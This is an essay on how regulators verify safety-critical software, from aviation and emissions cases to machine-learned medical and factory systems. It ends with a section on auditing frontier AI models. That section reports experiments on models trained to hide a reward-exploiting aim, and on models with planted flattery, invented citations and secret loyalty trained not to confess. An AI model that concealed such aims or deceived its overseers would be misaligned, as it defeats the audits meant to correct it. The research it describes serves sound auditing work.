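MCAS is the clearest example of how a wrong requirement can go undetected by both inspection and testing. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding mistakes. They wrote that in most computer-related accidents, the requirements had left something out or mishandled some condition. Rushby reached a similar conclusion about aircraft. Finding such errors requires validation, for instance with real users in realistic emergencies.

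General Motors exploited a known test before Volkswagen did. From 1991 to 1995, it sold Cadillacs that changed their fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which testers at the time always left off. The change stopped the engine from stalling but produced too much carbon monoxide. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Publishing tests lets manufacturers prepare honestly and lets outsiders repeat the results. Regulators can keep a published test for comparing cars and add others that manufacturers cannot predict. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed Volkswagen's software, said in a UC San Diego news release. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars on the road as well, with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the company.

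A good record is also weak evidence about a product that has changed, because the change may have introduced a new danger. AECL had years of experience with the old software, but only on machines with hardware locks. The Nimrod had flown for many years, but not always with in-flight refuelling equipment. Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, but almost none with a function that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one bad sensor.

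These cases cannot show how often such failures happen. They are famous because people died or a company committed a huge fraud, and because investigators left unusually good records. Investigators don't write reports about faults that a code reader or tester found in time, so the cases can't show which method prevents more accidents. Knowing the cause also makes it much easier to see which check would have worked.

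Luck and persistence affect which failures come to light. Thiruvengadam wrote that "serendipity played a major role" in the Volkswagen study, and Hager's persistence uncovered the typing fault in the Therac-25. Many other failures probably never become known. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the congressional audit office that found that the FDA heard about less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals.

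Regulators can learn more about how common a problem is by testing many products, including those that nobody suspects. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit that they had met in the laboratory, by more than six times on average, according to the University of Michigan. These models did not necessarily have software like Volkswagen's. Other manufacturers said openly that their cars reduced emission controls in some conditions, and claimed that the law allowed it. The road tests showed how common it was for cars to exceed the limit in real driving, but finding out how many manufacturers had cheated would have required examining the cars' software and deciding which exemptions were valid.

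## Studies of certifiers at work

A few sociologists and historians have studied how regulators make routine decisions, rather than the rare failed checks that investigators study. They interviewed engineers and officials and read agencies' files, and found that much of the work depends on judgements that aren't written in any rule.

### Judging the engineers

Before the FAA approves a new jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. John Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), a sociologist's study of how the FAA approves aircraft designs, uses this test as an example because it looks simple. The rules set the birds' speed at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250 knots, the highest speed allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA answered that 200 is the harsher test, because at that speed the fan blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Air Line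 Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this. Experts also argued about the weight and number of the birds, and about which part of the engine is most vulnerable.

FAA staff often know too little to settle such arguments. In 1989, an internal review found that FAA staff did not understand the Boeing 747-400's new flight management system well enough to help set the test requirements or to verify that the system met the rules. They had left almost all of this work to engineers employed by the manufacturer.

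Downer concludes that the FAA, unable to answer a technical question, instead answers a social one about which engineers deserve trust. He calls this "second-order" regulation. One engineer told him that peers are the best judges of who can do the work and who can merely "talk a good game". FAA staff deal with a company for years and hear the gossip about who is careful and who cares mostly about promotion. A British defence regulator, interviewed in 1996, described finding teams fit for safety-critical work in the same organization as teams unfit to program a fruit machine. An oil industry regulator asked contractors not to replace key people without consulting the regulator first.

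In 1998, the US National Research Council similarly recommended that the FAA examine the competence and integrity of design organizations rather than try to find problems in particular designs.

Interviews are good evidence of how regulators form their opinions, but not of whether those opinions are right. Checking that would require comparing regulators' trust in each team with the faults later found in its work, which Downer does not do. He quotes a small number of anonymous engineers, who may remember their good judgements better than their bad ones. Archival records, such as a 1989 review, are less prone to this problem because they were written at the time, but they seldom include gossip.

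### Reviewers on the company's payroll

Since the 1920s, Congress has let aviation regulators appoint private individuals to act for them. For aircraft designs, these are mostly Designated Engineering Representatives, experienced engineers who review work for the FAA while on the manufacturer's payroll. Between 1980 and 1992, their number rose by 330% while the FAA's certification staff grew by 31%. By 1992 there were 11 of them for every FAA employee doing this work, and over 30 in some of the most technical areas. GAO, the congressional audit office, estimated in 1993 that they carried out 90 to 95% of certification activities.

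Supporters of delegation argue that a reviewer who has worked on a system for years knows weak points that an official who visits a few times does not. They also point out that certifying a large aircraft takes more specialists than any regulator employs, as Aerospace Testing International explains, and that manufacturers in other countries do part of the work too. Rushby notes that European agencies charge companies for certification while the FAA does not, so the FAA has less money for its own reviewers.

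Critics see an obvious conflict of interest. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his co-author Wesley Smith complained in 1994 that the FAA relied on an "honor system". Academics warn more generally of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its regulator, often because the regulator depends on the industry for information.

Official inquiries have mostly replied that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. Manufacturers do have a commercial reason to care about safety. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. But certification is needed because self-interest is not enough. Downer points out that a company may stake its survival on a new aircraft, and that its engineers are unlikely to be impartial about a system they helped to build. Reviewers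 can also face schedule pressure long before an accident hurts sales.

Delegation went further in 2005, when the FAA introduced the Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA. Under an ODA, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own people who certify parts of its designs for the FAA. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the system in a law passed in December 2020. U.S. Code's *Title 49* contains the main changes:

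- Since January 2022, the FAA itself has had to approve each new member of a unit that works on aircraft design. It can withdraw its approval at any time, and it can't let the company approve its own nominees.
- Members must be technically qualified and "of good moral character".
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty.

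Except in routine cases, federal law also stops the FAA from delegating findings about critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing's belief that pilots would quickly correct MCAS was one such assumption. Congress kept delegation but took back some of the choice of whom to trust. The character requirement puts into law a judgement that the engineers Downer studied made informally.

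Protecting a reviewer from an employer is harder than banning interference. A panel set up under the 2020 law found that Boeing had reorganized its unit, which left managers fewer chances to retaliate against members, though they could still use salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, according to its statement on the *Review Panel's Final Report* (2024). A 2024 law also required ethics training for unit members, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization* explains.

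The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which clear each finished aircraft for delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In July 2026, it announced that Boeing could again issue all of them. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and the FAA had been issuing the certificates in alternate weeks since the previous September, with similar findings. This is a rare direct comparison of a company's inspectors with the government's. Its value is limited because Boeing's staff presumably knew whose week it was, and both groups may have overlooked the same defects. It also concerns the final check on each aircraft, which is much easier to repeat than a judgement about a new design.

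### Do audits drift away from the product?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave a general reason to worry about indirect checking. An auditor who can't examine an activity directly examines the organization's controls over it instead, so the organization learns to produce controls that are easy to audit. Eventually both sides have good records showing that the controls exist, and outsiders feel reassured, although nobody has looked closely at the activity.

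Drug companies' surplus validation paperwork fits this description, as do the unfinished Nimrod safety case, the IEC 62304 declarations that FDA accepts from device makers, and even the FAA's training. In 2004, GAO reviewed the records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken courses in subjects such as leadership and "total quality management".

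But this drift hasn't happened everywhere. Developers of Level A aircraft software now have to account for instructions that the compiler added, which brings reviewers closer to the product than they were in 1992. FDA's Pre-Cert pilot was the purest attempt to judge companies by their controls, and it failed partly because reviewers who received a summary of the controls kept asking about the product. Power's argument is most useful as a warning about what happens when it is hard to examine the product and easy to accept a record. Measuring the drift would require figures on how reviewers divided their hours between products and paperwork at several dates, which the studies described here don't have.

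According to Downer, the FAA publicly presents certification as a matter of rules and measurements and says little about how much it relies on company engineers. He thinks this partly protects the agency from the pressures Power describes, because officials can act on a bad feeling about a design team without having to turn it into a checklist that the team would learn to pass.

The drawback is that outsiders can't challenge a judgement they don't know about. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy, objects that a closed circle of experts also decides which knowledge counts. Aviation experts, for example, define a safe aircraft mainly as one that doesn't crash. Campaigners have argued for decades that smoke hoods and backward-facing seats would save lives in survivable crashes, but have struggled to get a hearing under that definition.

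### What counts as proof

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that specialists disagreed about what a mathematical proof is, even though proof seems to avoid the problem of trust because a valid proof should convince a stranger. He and his students and colleagues carried out dozens of interviews for *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of attempts to prove things about computers and to prove things with them.

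*Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof from rigorous argument. A formal proof is a chain of steps that each follow a stated rule of logic, so a machine can check it. A rigorous argument is one that convinces qualified mathematicians. The distinction mattered in 1976, when mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring countries must differ. The computer checked 1,936 configurations. Brian Hayes recounts in his review of MacKenzie's book for *American Scientist* (2002) that some mathematicians questioned whether the proof belonged in the literature, since no person could follow the whole argument.

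Proofs about programs can also fail when two variable names refer to the same place in memory. If y is 4, the instruction "x = y + 1" should set x to 5 and leave y unchanged. But if x and y share a location, y becomes 5 as well, and any proof that relied on y staying 4 is wrong. The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988 and called it a "category mistake" to apply proof to programs at all, because they run on physical machines that can behave in ways no theorem rules out. His objection limits what a proof can show but doesn't make proof useless, since engineers can prove things about the program's text and test the machine separately.

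The dispute had commercial consequences in the case of VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence researchers designed for safety-critical uses in the 1980s. Its backers said it had a proof of correctness, but the proof covered only some of the steps from the specification to the circuits. MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER* cites a report with the words "Partial Verification" in its title. A company that had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence, then went out of business before a court could decide what the claim of proof meant. MacKenzie warned specialists that customers and regulators would keep tempting them to claim more certainty than they had.

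Better tools have not ended the need for judgement. Pollack, a computer scientist, argues that believing a machine-checked proof depends on whether each step follows the rules and whether the theorem means what people say it means. A machine can check only the first. This distinction is close to the one between verification and validation. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan accept that proof is a social activity but deny that this counts against formal methods, which they think can help people work on proofs together.

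### Service records, and what a young industry lacks

Airliners turn out to be about as reliable as the FAA predicts, which is surprising if tests can't demonstrate one failure in a billion hours and regulators are judging people. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the FAA actually bases its predictions on how earlier aircraft performed. It satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm, then expects the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones.

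This works only because manufacturers change so little at a time. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also learn detailed lessons from accidents. Airliners have oval windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, and investigators found that stress had cracked the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had missed the problem. Such a specific lesson helps only if the next aircraft has a similar fuselage.

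Downer uses Concorde to show what happens without this history. Its wings, alloys and cruising height were all new to civil aviation. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, a rate he calculates is about ten times worse than that of conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence, since it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. But the small number of flights also supports his main point, because 50,000 flights could never have shown that Concorde was as safe as the Boeing 737, which had made about 232 million.

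Historians of engineering have answered this kind of scepticism by saying that engineers want things that are useful, not certain. As Edward Constant put it, "Most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer agrees, but says that ordinary success doesn't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because that is a claim to near certainty.

His account is weaker for software. The FAA still needs tests and analysis to decide that a change is harmless, so these matter more than he sometimes suggests. A new flight computer may also share less with its predecessor than a new wing does. When certifying the 747-400, the FAA delegated most in the branches that dealt with advanced computers, where its staff had the least experience. For novel software, the FAA seems to have relied on trust in people where it would have relied on a service record for a fuselage.

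Regulators of a new industry can write rules like aviation's in a few years, but the rules would not bring the skill, trust and memory of past failures that make them work. Skill is the easiest to get, because a regulator can hire people from the industry or place staff inside companies, and some AI developers now let outside assessors work inside them. Trust takes longer, because people have to make judgements and see how they turn out. *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* (Reiss and Mills, 2017) describes how much the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes, in which companies report their own violations, depend on trust.

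Nuclear power is about as old as jet travel, but in 2011 the world had only about 400 working reactors, of many different designs, so Downer thinks their operators could learn much less from one another's failures than airlines could. An AI service that answers 100 million questions a day, by contrast, reaches a billion uses in ten days, far faster than any aircraft accumulates flights. But if the developer replaces the model a few months later, nobody knows how much of that record applies to the new one.

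## How the same regulators treat machine-learned software

When developers retrain a model on new examples, nobody can tell how its behaviour has changed by reading its new parameters. Regulators of drug factories, medical devices and aircraft have therefore had to decide what other evidence to ask for. FDA has the most practice. It has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices since 1995, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). European drug regulators have drafted the most explicit list of tests, while aviation regulators have mostly published proposals.

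### Draft Annex 22, step by step

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of Annex 22, an addition to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates from many countries. It would also apply to factories outside Europe that export to the EU (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). The six-page draft (PIC/S, *Annex 22*) covers learned models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

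Suppose a drug maker wants to use a model to examine photographs of filled vials and reject those with cracks or floating particles. Some countries require drug makers to inspect every vial of an injectable medicine, and conventional image software often rejects good vials, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the drug industry's international association.

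The manufacturer would start by describing the model's intended use and every kind of input it will receive, including rare ones. For vials, that means each type of defect, each kind of glass and each production line. An expert in the process would have to approve this description before acceptance testing began.

Next, the manufacturer would set the scores the model must reach, such as the share of cracked vials it rejects and the share of good vials it accepts. The scores must be at least as high as those of the process the model replaces, so if human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 90%. Drapeau thinks this will trouble many companies, because most have never measured how often their staff make mistakes.

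The test photographs would have to represent the full range of vials, with enough of each kind to give statistical confidence. By the rule of three, to show that the model misses fewer than 1% of cracked vials, a tester needs to run it on 300 cracked vials with no misses. Ten types of defect would take 3,000 defective vials. If a defect occurs once in 10,000 vials, the factory would have to make 3 million vials to collect 300 examples. The factory would probably damage some vials on purpose, and then have to show that they resemble vials with natural defects. The draft discourages manufacturers from using AI to generate the test data.

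The test data would also have to be independent of the training data. People who train the model should never have had access to the test photographs, and the manufacturer should log each use of them. Otherwise the model might score well because it has memorized the test vials. Testing many versions on the same vials can also make a model look better than it is. A model that misses 1% of cracked vials has about a 5% chance of catching all 300. If developers try 20 such models whose mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

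During testing, the system would record which features of each photograph contributed to the decision, for example as a heat map over the picture, and someone would review them. If all the cracked vials in the photographs stood on a scratched tray, the model may have learned to reject scratched trays. It could still get excellent test results, but the heat map would show that it was relying on the tray. This review is the closest the draft comes to design inspection. It is much weaker than reading ordinary code, because knowing what mattered in one photograph doesn't tell the reviewer what the model will do with the next.

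The system would also log a confidence score for each of the model's answers. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model mark the vial "undecided" instead of classifying it.

Once the model is in use, the factory would monitor its performance and check that incoming photographs still resemble the ones used in testing, since a fading lamp could make them darker. If the factory bought vials from a new glassmaker, it would have to retest the model or justify not doing so. Even if a supplier had trained and tested the model, the factory would need to hold and review the documents for all these steps. This requirement is stricter than FDA's CSA guidance, under which a vendor's own evidence can be enough for some low-risk functions.

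### Less testing in exchange for human review

The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual job, and may need someone to review every output.

Human review can fail even when the reviewer is careful. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of problems in its factories. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Months later, someone compared the ratings by site and noticed that none of one site's problems had been rated high. Developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and gave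 low or medium ratings when they were missing, even to some problems that should have been rated high.

This is one consultant's anecdote, but any review that checks outputs one at a time has the same weakness. The reviewers could have found the pattern only by looking at many ratings together. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

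### Why the draft excludes generative AI

Only static and deterministic models qualify for critical uses under the draft. A static model stops learning once it is in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The draft also names generative AI and large language models as unsuitable for these uses. Staff could still use them for other work if a qualified person took responsibility for checking the output.

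The case for static models is strong, since last week's test results may not describe a model that has kept learning.

The case for deterministic models is weaker. If a model sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same cracked vial, one correct answer doesn't show how it will treat that vial next time. But testers can use a large random sample to estimate how often it is wrong, and the rule of three works for programs with random outputs. Drug makers already rely on tests whose results vary, such as measuring a medicine's potency with living cells. Determinism also doesn't make a model predictable, since a slightly different photograph of the same vial could get a different answer.

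Drapeau identifies better reasons why language models fit the draft badly:

- A manufacturer cannot inspect the huge body of text that a vendor used for training, so it can't show that its test cases were not in there.
- A language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
- A model can assign a high probability to a sentence that is false, so its confidence scores don't reliably show when it is wrong.
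- The vendor may change a model that it hosts without the manufacturer knowing.

Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than Drapeau suggests. The draft accepts test data that the manufacturer collects after training ends, so a factory could test a language model on incidents that happened after the vendor finished training it. A factory could also run its own frozen copy of a model with downloadable weights. Neither step would help with explanations or confidence scores.

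### The consultation and what followed

EMA (2026) told industry groups at a meeting in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments by October 2025. The groups there asked EMA to allow generative AI in critical uses if manufacturers controlled the risks. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters had to choose between judging a model by whether it was deterministic and judging it by its impact and how well a company could reduce the risks.

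EMA held a workshop on this in 2026, with an open session on 30 June and a closed one for the drafters on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts, including how reliably "guardrails" (controls around a model) can catch invented data, and whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) has speakers from industry associations presenting all six topics. The associations know the factories best, but many of their members want permission to use the technology, so the drafters had reason to look for evidence elsewhere too.

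In February, EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, record a delay to early 2027. In early November, Annex 22 was still a draft and still excluded generative AI.

Drug makers also have industry guidance. In July 2025, ISPE, the engineering association that publishes GAMP, issued its *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence*, which extends GAMP 5's risk-based approach to the data and models in AI systems.

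According to Drapeau, an FDA warning letter in April 2026 criticized a drug maker for using AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. FDA had told drug makers in 1987 to review the source code in such records, and it applied that duty to AI-generated documents without needing a new rule.

### Approving a device's changes in advance

A medical device maker must normally submit to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a device whose design rarely changes, such as a pump, than for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022, Congress let FDA approve a set of future changes together with the device, in what FDA calls a predetermined change control plan.

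FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what such a plan should contain. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make and sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the scores the new version must reach. The maker also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address those risks.

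In one of FDA's examples, software in an intensive care unit analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most two percentage points.

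The maker retrains the model and tests it on 2,000 emergencies that its developers have never seen. The new version catches 1,790 of them, or 89.5%, and gives far fewer false alarms. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably at least 88%, so the update passes and the maker can release it without asking FDA again. If the maker had tested it on only 200 emergencies and it had caught 179, the score would have been the same, but the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 85%, and the update would have failed.

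FDA's example compares each new version with the original device, not with the previous update. If each version could be two points worse than the one before, five updates could reduce the share of emergencies caught from 90% to 80% without any update failing its test.

Suppose the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker must file a new submission before advertising this, because the plan included no tests of prediction. The learned numbers might be the same as in an update that needed no submission, but the intended use is different. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings needs a new submission because it makes a planned change but judges the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol.

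Under a change plan, FDA approves particular changes and the tests for them, which is more specific than judging the company, as it tried to do in the abandoned Pre-Cert pilot. The maker runs the tests, records them under its quality system and decides whether the update passed. FDA doesn't review each result before the update goes out. This puts a lot of trust in the maker at a risky stage, since most of the software recalls that FDA studied in the 1990s came from changes made after release.

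FDA's broader advice on AI-enabled devices has taken longer. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft from January 2025 that covers a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after release. In April 2026, the head of FDA's device centre said it still planned to finalize the draft, MedTech Dive reported. In October the agency listed AI guidance among its priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

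As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices, proposing to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want an entirely new framework that treats these systems more like health care providers than devices.

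### Where DO-178 stops working

Suppose engineers want to add a camera to a cargo hold's fire system and use a model trained on pictures of smoky and clear holds to check its images for smoke. They can write a high-level requirement, such as "signal a fire within ten seconds of visible smoke". But DO-178 also calls for low-level requirements, and nobody can write one for each of several million learned numbers. Developers therefore can't meet the objectives for checking the code against those requirements and tracing it to them.

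Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy to achieve. The program runs much the same multiplications on every picture, so one picture may exercise nearly all the code. Coverage could reach 100% without revealing whether the model mistakes mist for smoke. A gap in coverage can expose an unused routine for a second gas bottle, but not a model's unwanted behaviour, which comes from the same numbers that every test uses.

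Developers can still use DO-178 for the ordinary code that does the multiplying, and perhaps for a whole learned component at Level D.

For more critical software, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance", described in a March 2024 concept paper. Engineers first define the conditions in which the component may operate. For the camera, these might include dim light, tightly packed cargo and mist from damp fruit. The engineers then show that their data cover these conditions. They also keep the test data separate and record how they trained the model. They test the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion may round the learned numbers and change some answers. EASA draws the process as a W, the V model with extra steps in the middle for data and training.

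The concept paper covers models that assist people or work alongside them. It leaves more autonomous systems for later and excludes models that keep learning in service. EASA did not expect to accept learned components at Levels A and B until it had more experience. Since the fire software is Level A, engineers could not let the camera release the gas. They might let it show the crew a picture and a warning while the ordinary sensors controlled the gas, provided a false or missing warning would have less serious consequences. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI.

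The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in July 2024. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It is a plan of work, so it doesn't explain how a company can get a learned component approved.

Data are likely to be the hardest part of EASA's approach. They were already the weak point in the study of the learned battery monitor, and a battery has far fewer possible conditions than a camera's view.

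### Limits on use, change and data

In all three industries, regulators who cannot rely on code review add limits that make tests more informative by protecting the assumptions behind the rule of three. A narrow intended use keeps real inputs close to the tested ones. Controls on changes to the software keep earlier test results relevant, and keeping test data separate from training data prevents a model from passing by memorizing the test cases.

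| | Drug factories (EU draft) | Medical devices (FDA) | Aircraft (EASA's concept paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No generative AI in critical uses | Only the uses FDA has authorized | Not yet at Levels A and B |
| Change | No learning in service; assess every change for retesting | Planned changes allowed if they pass agreed tests | No learning in service |
| Data | Representative, and closed to the people who train the model | Representative, and hidden from developers | Representative of defined operating conditions |

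How strict these limits are depends partly on what testing can show. An alarm that catches 90% of emergencies may be worth having, and a few thousand cases are enough to check that figure. Neither testing nor inspection can show that a learned model meets aviation's one-in-a-billion target, so EASA has good reason to begin with less critical uses.

Industry groups object that such limits can keep out useful systems. IFPMA calls the EU draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and suggests that companies could agree on future changes with regulators in advance, much as FDA allows for devices. It also suspects that regulators hold software to a higher standard than people. Drapeau similarly argues that factories have always depended on staff who give different answers on different days, and manage this with training, procedures and supervision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments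 on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to helpful tools.

The comparison with people is fair but incomplete. A model can repeat the same mistake at every factory that uses it, while a tired inspector's mistakes are limited to one shift. Staff also tend to trust software that is usually right, a problem IFPMA itself acknowledges. The limits still allow many useful products. FDA has authorized 1,450 devices, though nobody knows how many others companies never built or submitted because of the rules.

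The objection is strongest against a ban based on the type of model. A language model that sorts incident reports might make fewer mistakes than the people who do it now, and a factory could test both on the same new reports. If the model did better, the randomness of its outputs would be a poor reason to reject it. The factory would still need to know when the vendor changed the model, and to watch for errors like the one at Bhandari's packaging site, which can't be seen in any single report.

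## What audits of frontier AI models have found

A drug maker can test an inspection model by collecting cracked vials and counting how many it misses. Auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have no comparable set of failures to count. They try to find out whether a model would deceive its users, hide what it can do or sabotage its developer's work, ideally before any of this happens. Companies have mostly given auditors access voluntarily, so the companies decide how much the auditors see.

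### The dispute over access

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internals and how its developer builds and uses it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
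|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any prompt | Run tests and try to provoke bad answers |
| White-box | The learned numbers and the activity inside the model, with permission to retrain it | Search for failures more efficiently; look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, plans for use and the company's own test results | Trace faults to their causes; aim tests at likely weaknesses |

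An auditor with black-box access looks for failures by changing a prompt, seeing what happens and trying again. With white-box access, the auditor can also calculate which change would push the model hardest toward a forbidden answer, and can retrain the model slightly. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, and retraining it not to refuse shows what someone who stole or modified it could get from it.

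Casper and colleagues also think that outputs can mislead auditors. A commercial chatbot may have a filter that blocks bad answers, and an outsider can't tell whether the model or the filter prevented them. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests that used a published driving cycle.

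Google took the opposite position in 2021 when lobbying the European Union over its AI law, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about how a learned model will behave, but Casper and colleagues are asking for much more than the code.

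Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied to Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. They had objected that black-box auditors must guess which inputs matter. O'Neil answered that she uses all the historical data she can get, rather than guessing, and sees how a system treated real people. They had also objected that such audits don't explain failures or help anyone fix them. She thinks auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause, because someone who did both would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix.

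O'Neil's argument works well for the systems she has in mind, which make one kind of decision about many people. Suppose a hiring tool scores 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 30% of the men and 20% of the women. An auditor can see the gap in the records without understanding the tool, and can check later whether it has closed.

Casper and colleagues write about systems that include general-purpose models not yet on sale. A model that nobody has used has no historical data. If a model sabotaged its developer's work once in a million tasks, even a year of records might contain no example that anyone had noticed. An auditor then has to ask what the model could do, and can't learn that from how real people were treated in the past.

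The two positions are also closer than their titles suggest. O'Neil's method does not require access to a model's internals, but it needs more than a chat window because it depends on records that companies provide or that regulators force them to provide. Casper and colleagues include information about how a system is used in their definition of outside-the-box access.

### Looking for a planted objective

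Researchers can test how much access helps by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it, as Basili and Selby did with ordinary programs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, led by Anthropic.

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. In one study, researchers invented a list of flaws in reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They trained a model on made-up documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

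Four teams, who knew nothing about the aim, then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, but the winners had both white-box and outside-the-box access, so it doesn't show which kind of access mattered more. The training data may have made the task unusually easy, because it contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A company that had accidentally given its model a bad aim would have no such documents. The black-box group also had only one team, whose failure could partly reflect skill or luck.

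Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country, by training models either on examples of the behaviour or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of the different tools they gave it.

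| What the agent could use | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words another model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of what the model expected a user to write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

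The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools raised the average slightly, from 40.2% to 46.9%, on the models that were easiest to audit, and made hardly any difference on models trained from examples. These results seem to contradict the earlier experiment, but no tool gave the agent the training data, which the successful teams had in 2025. The best black-box tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, since they write part of the model's reply for it or bypass the chat format, and a company may not let the public do either.

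Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent ignored the evidence, failed to pick it out from irrelevant results or didn't draw the right conclusion from it. A skilled person might get more from the same white-box tools.

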